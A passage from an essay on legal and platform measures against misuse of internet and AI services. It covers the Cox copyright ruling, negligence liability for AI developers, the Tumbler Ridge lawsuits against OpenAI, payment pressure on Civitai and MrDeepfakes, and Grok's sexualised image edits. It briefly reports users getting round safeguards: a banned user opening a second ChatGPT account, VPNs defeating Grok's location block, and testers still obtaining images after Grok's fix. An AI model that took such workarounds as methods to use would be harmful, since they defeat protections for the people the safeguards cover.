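Cox could match each IP address to a subscriber's account. It said it sent a warning after the second notice. After more notices, it suspended the connection until the subscriber responded. If the notices continued, it suspended the connection until the subscriber called and received a warning over the phone. A subscriber with 13 notices could lose the service altogether.

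Cox disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. The music companies also pointed to statements by Cox employees who were frustrated with the notices and preferred to protect subscription revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified, which would mean that disconnection was seldom necessary. But the figure comes from Cox's own brief, and some subscribers who stopped appearing in the notices may have hidden their copying with a VPN.

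In 2019, a jury found that Cox had wilfully enabled the copying of more than 10,000 works. The jury awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work, as Stohr notes in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributory infringement, because the company had continued to serve subscribers it knew would infringe.

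### What the earlier rule encouraged

Lower courts had generally held a company liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protected internet providers that had a reasonable policy for disconnecting repeat infringers. Cox could not use this "safe harbour" because a court had already found that it had no such policy in the relevant years (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, 2026).

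These rules gave providers a strong reason to disconnect subscribers. If a subscriber pays $1,000 a year, damages for a single song at the jury's rate would equal 100 years of that subscriber's fees. Like Hamdani's web host, a provider in this position could lose far more by keeping a doubtful customer than by cutting one off.

The people who lose their connection may have done nothing wrong. A household, café or student dormitory usually has one IP address, and Cox cannot tell which person there copied a song. Cox also supplies hospitals, military bases and smaller internet companies that have thousands of customers of their own. If Cox disconnects a family because of a teenager's downloads, a parent who works from home loses the connection too. The family can switch to a competitor if one serves their street. Disconnection therefore prevents the most copying where there is no other provider,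 but it also does the most harm there to the other people who share the connection.

The opposite worry is that a provider with no legal risk will ignore notices. Cox's record gives this some support, since Cox disconnected very few subscribers even when it could be liable. But it did send warnings, and the 98 percent figure suggests they may have been worth sending. No one knows how many lawful users a stricter policy would have cut off.

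### The Supreme Court's two routes to liability

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, in an opinion that six others joined, wrote that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways.

One way to hold a provider liable for its customers' infringement is to show that it induced the infringement by actively encouraging it. The file-sharing company Grokster did this when it promoted its software as a tool for copying music and films. The other way is to show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, so that the service has no substantial lawful use. Sony avoided liability for its Betamax video recorder in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a television programme to watch later.

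Cox had discouraged copying, and its internet service has countless lawful uses, so neither route to liability was available. Continuing to serve particular accounts that it knew would infringe was not enough to make Cox liable. The music companies objected that Congress would not have created a safe harbour in 1998 if providers faced no liability. Thomas answered that the 1998 law only supplies a defence and doesn't make anybody liable.

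Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not with limiting liability to those two routes. She would have asked whether Cox had aided and abetted its subscribers under the common-law rules that apply to other wrongs. Aiding and abetting also requires intent, but a court can infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. For example, a person who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may be liable even without wanting anyone shot.

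In her view, Cox lacked that kind of knowledge. A notice identified a connection, not the person using it, who could even be a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She compared Cox to the gun manufacturers that Mexico had sued over cartel violence. The manufacturers knew that some dealers sold to cartels, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which ones. At most, Cox had been indifferent, which is not enough for aiding and abetting.

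Sotomayor objected that the majority had left internet providers with no reason to use the safe harbour. A provider could now, without fear of liability, sell a connection to a customer who admits that another provider cut him off after years of piracy. This is a fair criticism of the incentives, but it doesn't show that providers will stop responding to notices. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress might investigate whether they will.

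Her approach would probably treat the provider of a hosted AI model less favourably than it treats Cox, because the provider can examine what a customer asks for and an individual's account usually has one user. An application company whose account serves thousands of people would be more like the smaller internet companies that Cox supplies. But only two justices took this approach. Under the majority's rule, a copyright owner would normally have to prove inducement, because a general-purpose model has so many lawful uses.

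### Claims the ruling leaves open

According to the Congressional Research Service, the ruling will make it harder to sue AI companies when users generate material that infringes copyright. The ruling does not protect a company that infringes copyright itself. The table shows how it affects five kinds of claim over what a customer did.

| Claim | What the injured party must show | Effect of the ruling |
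| --- | --- | --- |
| Contributory copyright infringement | The provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it | Limits claims to these two routes |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | The provider could supervise the infringer and profited directly | None: the Court declined to review this issue |
| Aiding and abetting another wrong | The provider intended to help the wrong succeed | None directly |
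| Negligence | The provider failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | None directly |
| Product liability | The product was defective and caused the injury | None directly |

Vicarious infringement could matter more for AI companies than it did for Cox. The appeals court rejected that claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so earned nothing extra from infringement. A model provider that charges for each request earns more when a customer makes more infringing copies, so a court might find that it profits directly. The provider also has more power than Cox did to supervise its customers.

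*U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicts that defendants will cite the ruling in trademark cases, and that copyright owners will ask Congress for a new law but probably fail because the major interest groups will not agree on one. An argument for extending the ruling to negligence would be much weaker, because the justices were interpreting a copyright doctrine that requires intent, and a person can be negligent without intending harm.

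### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence is the only form of civil liability for injury that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Product liability is less certain because no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Many legal scholars prefer strict liability for AI, under which a developer must pay for harm even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with reservations, and much of his argument concerns misuse.

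Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, although it had only supplied good lessons. He thinks virtually every court would reject that result. He also imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a copy of a model's weights to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnoses a patient. The university may be liable, but the developer shouldn't be unless it had reason to suspect that the university would be careless.

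Strict liability would also make models too cautious. When people ask about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, most benefit from an accurate answer, and a few may use it to harm themselves. Under strict liability, the developer would have the same reason to refuse everyone as Hamdani's web host. Under negligence, the developer would pay damages only if providing the answer was unjustified.

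Lichtman and Posner proposed a subsidy to remedy lost benefits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy to AI developers would not change how their models answer particular questions. A strictly liable developer would still save money by refusing a risky question, whatever the size of the subsidy. Only a subsidy for specific answers in specific circumstances would help, and he doubts that a government could run one.

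Some advocates of strict liability would limit it to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary is hard to draw. Finding flaws in computer code helps both defenders and attackers, and the danger increases gradually with the model's skill. He would prefer that courts require more care as the risk increases, which negligence law already allows.

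Negligence law does not make a developer liable for all the misuse it could foresee. A car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive badly, but American courts have held that dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a driving licence. Judges can make such "no-duty" rulings when liability would burden ordinary business too heavily. Ramakrishnan thinks courts may often need to dismiss AI misuse claims early for the same reason.

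But Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible that developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse. For example, a model might give a suicidal user information that helps him kill himself. If the developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have picked up strong signs of distress, Ramakrishnan thinks the family should have some prospect of redress. He does not try to say exactly where the limit should be, so his argument is more useful for choosing a legal rule than for deciding a particular case.

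Negligence law usually covers physical injury and property damage but covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, which leaves a serious gap for fraud. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer might have no negligence claim against the provider of the model that wrote the scammer's messages, even if the provider was careless. Ramakrishnan proposes extending the duty to models that themselves behave like fraudsters, but this would not obviously help someone defrauded by a human.

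He also warns that liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose their models' risks, because what they find can become evidence against them. He concludes that courts alone cannot govern the most advanced AI and that the United States urgently needs regulators or independent experts who can check developers' precautions in advance.

### The argument for holding only the user liable

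A US Senate bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. In an article about the bill, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejects provider liability and argues that providers are unlikely to be the least-cost avoiders, the parties who can prevent the violation most cheaply.

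A brokerage firm that uses a general-purpose model already has a compliance department that knows the firm's business and the rules. Even an individual investor can usually get legal advice about one planned trade for less than a provider would spend preparing for every possible violation by every customer. Cato adds that regulators and plaintiffs would pursue the provider anyway, because it is prominent and can afford a large settlement. Providers would then regularly pay for others' violations.

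This argument is persuasive for customers who want to obey the law and can pay for their mistakes. It doesn't work for someone who intends to commit fraud, since legal advice will not stop him, and especially not for someone planning a shooting, who may not expect to be alive for a trial. In such cases a court has to compare the provider with others who could have intervened, including the police, and ask what each of them knew.

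### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a school before shooting herself, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for discussing scenarios involving gun violence (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has said that it considered telling the police but did not, and that she got around the ban with a second account (Fortune, 2026).

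The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in the British Columbia Supreme Court in March. In April, victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and a dangerously defective product, according to Michigan Public (2026). Thirty more plaintiffs, including students and teachers, sued in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

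The province itself sued on September 21. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Newsday reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His apology does not establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert the police.

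In September OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the victims' suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve "local law enforcement, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation, and schools" there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). This argument concerns which court should hear the cases, but OpenAI could later adapt it into a defence that other institutions were better placed to prevent the attack.

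Several other cases concern violence by ChatGPT users. Florida's attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice. The state has separately sued OpenAI for failing to warn users that the chatbot could be dangerous, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Such a warning would be a notice to customers, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI should have warned the police about one customer, whom its staff had already identified.

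Cox lacked this kind of specific knowledge. Having it makes it easier to argue that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm, but much less so that OpenAI intended it. The Gebala lawsuit accuses the company of both negligence and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting," according to Newsday. In an American court, OpenAI's decision to close the account would be strong evidence that it did not want the attack to succeed.

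### A duty to warn and a duty to block

OpenAI tried to stop serving Van Rootselaar, as a duty to block would have required, but she opened another account. A duty to warn would have required OpenAI to tell someone who could intervene in person, and a warning can work whichever chatbot the customer uses next. The lawsuits allege that police had dealt with her before and removed firearms from her home, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*.

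That allegation can help either side. It suggests that the police were able and willing to act on a threat. But OpenAI could answer that the police already knew she was dangerous, so a report might have changed little. To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs will have to show that a warning in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February.

Mistaken warnings are also more harmful than mistaken bans. A novelist banned over a violent scene can appeal or use another model, but if the police suspect her of planning a massacre, they may search her home. If a provider flags 1,000 accounts for apparent plans of violence and two of the users would attack someone, reporting all 1,000 would expose 998 harmless people to investigation and take up a great deal of police time. Reporting would be much easier to justify if trained staff could first narrow the list to 50 without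 losing the two.

A provider can therefore reasonably ban an account on weaker evidence than it would need to report the user to the police. The difficult issue in the Tumbler Ridge cases is whether OpenAI's evidence was strong enough to justify a report as well as a ban. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI staff recommended a report after reading the conversations. If they did, that would be important evidence that a report was justified.

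The Gebala lawsuit also asks the court to order OpenAI to ban users whose accounts it has deactivated for violent misuse. To enforce such a ban, OpenAI would have to recognise a banned user who signs up again with a new name and email address. It could check the identity of everyone who opens an account, but then millions of lawful users would lose their anonymity, and the banned person could still go to a competitor. Warnings also depend on knowing who the user is, because police can do little with a report about an email address that nobody can trace.

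A duty to warn could deter people with violent thoughts from discussing them with a chatbot that could have talked them out of acting. The duty could also lead providers to flag fewer dangerous users, unless a law specified which threats every provider must look for and report. OPB reported that Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that Tumbler Ridge showed the risk of leaving such decisions to the companies. Even a reporting law would not help detect someone who ran an open-weight model privately.

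## Civitai and MrDeepfakes: cutting off AI deepfake sites

No provider can refuse a request from someone who runs an open-weight image model on a home computer. But many people who make sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people) still depend on websites, some for files that adapt the model to a particular woman's face and others for an audience. In spring 2025, payment companies pushed Civitai, the main source of those files, into removing them. MrDeepfakes, a leading site for finished videos, closed after losing a supplier. Users saved thousands of the files elsewhere, and people posted more fakes on other sites, although it is uncertain how much of that increase the closure caused.

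### How a small file copies a likeness

Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, was the first widely popular image model that anyone could download. It can make realistic images of women, but a written prompt alone won't reliably produce the likeness of a particular woman. A user can get that likeness by training the model further on photographs of her.

Retraining the whole model takes a lot of computing power, so most users instead train an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts the model's calculations without changing its original weights. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), saves space by storing the correction in compressed form. For a layer that is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a million in all, the adapter might store two strips of 8,000 numbers each, which are multiplied together to give a correction for the entire grid. The adapter works only with the base model, and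 together they let a user put the woman in any scene the model can draw.

Once Stable Diffusion was public, its developer could not stop anyone from using it this way. But downloading an adapter was easier than making one, and most people who wanted one went to Civitai. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models there tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded almost 15 million times. Only 2,804 people had uploaded them, and one person had uploaded 975. Among the more popular versions of two families of image models, 1,884 on Civitai copied real people, compared with 197 on Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models.

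A few thousand people were therefore supplying a much larger number of users, mostly through Civitai. This made the site a chokepoint, though a weaker one than a bank, because users can keep the adapters they download and copy them for others.

Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its own pages but allowed adapters that copied them. It couldn't see what users made with the adapters on their own computers. It could rarely tell the intended use from the files either, because an adapter of an actress can produce a film parody or a sexual fake. But there were strong hints of misuse. In the same comparison of popular models, 96 percent of those that copied real people depicted women, and Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the subjects had consented. Some subjects were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

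### Civitai loses its card processor

In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. The new rules also covered hypnosis and guns pointed at people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still allowed likenesses of real people, but it stopped their makers from earning money from them and made the likenesses harder to find.

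This did not satisfy the processor. Around May 20, Civitai announced that card payments would stop on May 23. From then on, nobody could start a new membership or buy Buzz, the site's currency for generating images, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

On May 22 Civitai banned all likenesses of real people. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The old processor had already decided to leave, so the ban was one of the conditions for finding a new one.

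LA Weekly attributed the processor's decision to discomfort with AI-generated explicit content. If that is right, the processor's objection went well beyond images that harm identifiable women. Removing images of real people earlier might therefore not have saved Civitai's account, because the site also hosted a great deal of pornography showing people who do not exist.

Civitai's notice also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had signed that week. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. An adapter isn't an image, though, so it is unclear whether the Act required Civitai to remove the files. The payment companies had more influence over the tools than the Act did.

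The likeness ban applied whatever the context, so it caught lawful material, including images suitable for children and fan art of film characters such as Harrison Ford's Indiana Jones. The deleted files included two of Vladimir Putin, which someone might have wanted for satire. But the vast majority were of female celebrities. A fan who can no longer make pictures of Indiana Jones loses much less than a woman whose colleagues are sharing a fake sexual image of her. The likeness ban is therefore easier to defend than the April rules, which removed lawful pictures of imaginary people.

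Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, so that some likeness models might return. Verifying consent would suit the problem better than guessing what a user will do with a model. An actor who agreed to a parody could let people download a model of their likeness, and someone who had never heard of Civitai would be protected by default.

### Where the files went

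Civitai's users began saving files as soon as the payment pressure became public. They organised on the chat service Discord, but Civitai made many of the files inaccessible sooner than they had expected. One user said "many thousands" of files could not be backed up, according to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025).

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The reporter took a list of deleted models compiled by two University of Zurich researchers and looked up the models on a website the archivists had built to track the copies.

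Before the ban, the same researchers, Wagner and Cetinic (2025), counted 33,804 adapters of real people on Civitai as of January 19, 2025, in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. The 5,000 copies equal about 15 percent of that total.

This share is only a rough guide to how much survived. Civitai kept accepting likeness models for four months after the survey, and in December 2024 alone, users had uploaded almost 2,400 with the "Celebrity" tag. 404 Media reported that Civitai eventually deleted at least 50,000. If there were exactly 5,000 copies, the share would fall to at most 10 percent. But the 5,000 figure includes only copies that a reporter could find on one site. Nobody knows how many others are on private computers, in closed chat groups or on smaller sites.

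The share of files saved is also a poor measure of how much demand they can meet. According to Hawkins and colleagues' figures, the 100 most popular celebrity models made up 0.3 percent of the total but nearly 10 percent of downloads. If the archivists saved popular files first, 15 percent of the files could satisfy far more than 15 percent of the users. An adapter depicting a little-known woman was probably less likely to remain publicly available, but whoever made it may still have it.

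Other users and model makers moved to Tensor.Art, a site similar to Civitai. In July 2025 Tensor.Art announced that it too was "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of real celebrities because of payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. By November it had reportedly moved all adult content to a separate paid service.

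Tensor.Art's restrictions show an advantage of acting through payment companies. A rule that applied only to Civitai would have let its users move to Tensor.Art, but payment companies could put pressure on both sites because both needed to accept cards. The same pressure is harder to apply to Hugging Face, which hosts an enormous range of unrelated AI work. A processor that threatened to cut it off over 5,000 obscurely named files would endanger the business of thousands of lawful developers.

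Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. The company did not respond when 404 Media asked how it planned to moderate the models re-uploaded from Civitai. In July 2026 a European watchdog reported that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain request, and it put the share of tools with any moderation at 3 percent (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*).

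Tools like these reduce the value of removing likeness files. A user who can upload a photograph and ask for the clothes to be removed doesn't need an adapter trained on the woman in it. *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), from the face recognition software company CaraComp, warns that one ordinary photo is now enough to make such an image. Hosted services, including xAI's chatbot Grok, have also produced them. The library of adapters was a chokepoint in early 2025, but its importance depended on a weakness in the image models of the time.

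### Requests that stayed online

Civitai also struggled to enforce rules it had adopted without a deadline from a payment company. Its users could offer Buzz to anyone who would make a particular image or adapter for them. For *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 of these requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 were for likenesses of real people, and 289 of those were for likenesses of women. Only 24 were explicitly sexual, but a buyer could request an innocent-looking adapter and then use it to make sexual images.

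Civitai prohibited requests for real people in August 2024, nine months before it extended the ban to the whole site. Some of these requests, including sexual ones, were still on the site when Ghosh and colleagues wrote their paper, though they don't say how many. The remaining pages don't prove that anyone was still trading, because users had already paid out on 84 percent of all requests when the researchers collected them. The data also end before May 2025, so they can't show whether the wider ban changed what people asked for.

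Civitai enforced its rules carelessly. Its notice that only non-sexual images of real people were acceptable appeared on 86 percent of the non-sexual requests for real people but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones, where it was most needed. Ghosh and colleagues found these requests by having a language model sort them and a person check the results, which Civitai could have done too.

### MrDeepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

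By November 2023, MrDeepfakes hosted about 43,000 finished deepfake videos, which depicted some 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views. The site was itself a product of displacement, having opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum.

The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on April 28, 2025. Besides creating the new crime, the Act requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's report. On May 5, MrDeepfakes announced it was shutting down because a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn its service. The timing suggests the provider was worried about the Act, but nobody has confirmed this.

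Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened next on three other sites: the anonymous message board 4chan and two they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. For each site, they counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025 in the sections where users shared or requested fake sexual images and in sections for other kinds of pornography.

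The researchers used a synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the two events, because a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading if all posting was growing anyway. A computer picks the blend of activity in ordinary sections that best matches the deepfake section in the weeks before the events. Suppose that until April the deepfake section closely followed a blend of 60 percent of the activity in one ordinary section and 40 percent of the activity in another. If the same blend predicts 1,000 posts for a week in June, and the deepfake section gets 1,700, the estimated effect is 700 posts.

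To check whether such a gap could be a coincidence, the researchers repeated the procedure for each ordinary section, as if the events had affected it instead. They then ranked the sections by how far each departed from its prediction after the events, relative to how far it had departed before them. A given section would rank first of 27 by chance about one time in 27.

| Section | Weekly measure | Average gap from prediction | Rank |
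| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
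| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

The increase on Website A was large compared with the roughly 1,500 posts a week that its deepfake section averaged over the whole study. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the new law and the closure mostly moved activity from one site to another and did not reduce it.

### Did the closure cause the rise?

The timing on Website A is a serious problem for that conclusion. Posting there began to exceed the prediction in mid-March, while MrDeepfakes was still open and about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro noticed this and reran the analysis with a start date of March 16, the deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content under Britain's Online Safety Act. With that start date, the break from the prediction was much sharper.

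The study suggests that users may have been anticipating the American law or reacting to the British one. That is possible, since Website A would be a natural refuge. It appears to ignore removal requests, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. MrDeepfakes had not yet closed in March, so users could not have been fleeing its closure then. The closure may have added to the rise later, but how much cannot be determined from the study.

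It also can't separate the effects of the closure from those of the Act, because they came a week apart. Civitai introduced its new rules and likeness ban in the same few weeks, which gave people who made or collected fakes another reason to look for a new site.

Better technology could also produce this pattern. A synthetic control works only if nothing else affects deepfakes differently from other pornography. Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when a new open image model, Flux, came out. A similar improvement in spring 2025 would have increased the posting of fakes while leaving the sections for ordinary photographs unchanged, and the estimated effect of the Act and the closure would have included that difference.

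The figure of 111 contributors includes returning members, because it counts anyone who had not posted in the previous two months. Over the 23 weeks after the House vote, it adds up to about 2,560 people, although some may be counted more than once. An earlier study counted only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes. Some of that site's viewers may have started posting elsewhere after it closed, but its regular contributors alone can't easily explain an increase of this size on one site.

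The results from the other two sites are weaker. Website B's "AI-generated" section can include people who do not exist, and its more relevant "Fakes" section barely differed from the prediction. Users of Website B also choose their own labels, so some may have switched labels.

4chan was offline from April 14 to 25, immediately before the House vote, which makes its usual level of activity harder to judge. With only ten sections to compare, a given section would also rank first by chance one time in ten. The researchers read a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request board, and 86 percent asked for fake sexual images of real people. The posters often described the victims as girlfriends, wives, classmates or coworkers. MrDeepfakes officially allowed only deepfakes of celebrities, so probably few of these posters lost a supplier when it closed.

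Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report "clear net growth", but they measured growth only on the sites they studied. Calculating net growth across the whole web would require subtracting what MrDeepfakes' users stopped posting and adding what they posted on sites outside the study. It would also require measuring viewing, but the study counts only posts. Most of those 1.5 billion views presumably came from people who never posted, so the data would not show whether they lost interest after the closure.

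Displacement is still reasonable to expect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research by Zeng, Danaher and Smith on two large American sex advertising sites that closed in 2018, shortly after Congress passed laws against sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visitors had increased on sites outside the reach of American law.

The study also suggests that the Act's passage did not scare people out of posting fakes, since activity did not clearly fall on any of the three sites. But a criminal law may deter little until prosecutors use it. The study could not test the 48-hour rule because it ended in September 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up their removal procedures. The rule will probably do little on 4chan, where most posts disappear within days anyway, or on Website A if it keeps ignoring requests.

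### Fewer casual users, more effort, less visibility

There is little direct evidence for the argument that these measures made casual users give up, even if determined ones moved elsewhere. *Beyond the Peak* (2025), an analysis by a Civitai user, compared the first four days of July with the same days in the previous four months and found that users published 12 percent fewer images. The comparison covers only a few days and includes every kind of image, so the drop may well have come from lawful users who disliked the new rules or could no longer pay by card.

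If the rise in requests on 4chan is real, it suggests the opposite. People who ask strangers to make fake images probably lack the skill to make them alone, so they are the people extra difficulty should discourage. Browsing records like those in the British piracy study could settle the question by showing whether former visitors to Civitai and MrDeepfakes went to other sites or stopped.

There is better evidence that making fakes became harder, at least for a while. In a chat group, Maiberg found a prolific maker of fakes who complained that the removal of the models "really affect me". Others complained that models they wanted were already gone. Civitai turned to cryptocurrency, which is less convenient than a card for most customers. But Maiberg expected the disruption to be short, because the people who made the adapters could upload them elsewhere.

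Some users responded by learning to make deepfakes without the websites. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* describes people teaching one another to make images in private as the legal risks of sharing them increased. The effort of learning will put some people off, but once the others have learned, they no longer depend on a website or payment company that could refuse them. An image kept private does less harm than a public one, but it can still become public later.

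The measures made this material less visible. MrDeepfakes had been the top search result for sexual deepfakes of celebrities until it closed. On Hugging Face, the copied adapters had names like "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them. To find them, a user had to know about the archivists' separate website.

Much of the harm from a deepfake depends on who sees it. A fake that appears when an employer searches for a woman's name can damage her far more than the same fake in an obscure forum. Closing a prominent site could therefore reduce harm even if the number of fakes kept growing. Authorities have continued to pursue such sites directly. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney seized 12 celebrity deepfake sites with videos of about 1,200 people, according to *12 celebrity deepfake websites seized by Manhattan DA* (Bradbury, 2026).

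Hiding the files also makes it harder for victims to get them removed. A woman could search Civitai for her own name and ask the site to remove her likeness. She is unlikely to find and report a model of herself on Hugging Face if the file is called "Test model".

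## Grok's image tool: a provider changes its own model

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted its pictures on X, the social network Musk also owns. His companies could therefore examine every request and result there, whereas Civitai could not see what its users made with the files they downloaded. Musk's companies could also change the tool for all users at once. They changed it in January 2026, after users had Grok make millions of sexualised images. Testers still got such images from Grok afterwards, and no published count shows how far the total fell.

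### Millions of images in 11 days

On December 29, 2025, X gave users a feature for altering photographs of real people, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. A user could mention Grok in a public conversation and ask it to show a woman in a bikini, without her clothes or in a sexual pose, and the picture would appear in the same conversation. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of these images, observes that this reduced several steps to one. With most other tools, a person has to save the photograph, upload it, download the result and find somewhere to post it.

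The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many sexualized images resulted. The newspaper's figures are from its article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), and CCDH's are from Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

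| | The New York Times | CCDH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | Nine days | 11 days, from December 29 |
| All images by Grok | More than 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Sexualised images | At least 1.8 million, counting only women | About 3 million, counting women, men and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images, classed 12,995 as sexualised with the help of AI, and scaled the result up. A sample that large gives the percentage to within about one point, so classification mistakes matter much more than chance. The two estimates are also closer than they look, because almost 2 million of CCDH's sexualised images showed women, not far above the newspaper's deliberately cautious minimum.

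CCDH did not assess whether the people in the pictures had agreed to the edits, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Some users may have edited photos of themselves, so 3 million may overstate the number of victims' images. Both estimates leave out anything people made privately in Grok's separate app.

CCDH's figure for children, about 23,000 images, is less precise. It is based on roughly 100 images in the sample, so the true number could be a fifth higher or lower from sampling error alone. It covers sexualised images of people who were likely to be children, some of which might not meet a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even a small fraction of 23,000 would be a very serious failure for a mainstream product.

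### A paywall, then a block on edits

On January 9, X limited the feature to paying subscribers. It later said this would help hold people accountable if they used Grok to break the law or X's rules. Subscribers have usually given the company a payment card, which makes abusers easier to trace. But subscribers who weren't worried about being traced could keep misusing the tool, and non-subscribers lost it whatever they had been using it for. By CCDH's figures, about 1.6 million of the images from those 11 days were not sexualised, but the number made by non-subscribers is unknown.

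The second change, on January 14, targeted the misuse itself. X said it had introduced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The German broadcaster DW reported that this applied to subscribers too. X also stopped users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal.

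Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) has a broader headline than X's wording supports. The block on edits applied to the Grok account on X. The block on new images depended on the user's location, which a VPN can disguise. X did not mention the separate Grok app when describing either block.

Journalists found these gaps at once. On the evening of the announcement, reporters with a free account on the Grok app could still generate revealing images of a person in a bikini (*X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*). The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the block was not yet working on X either. *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed* described tests that found a "patchwork of limitations".

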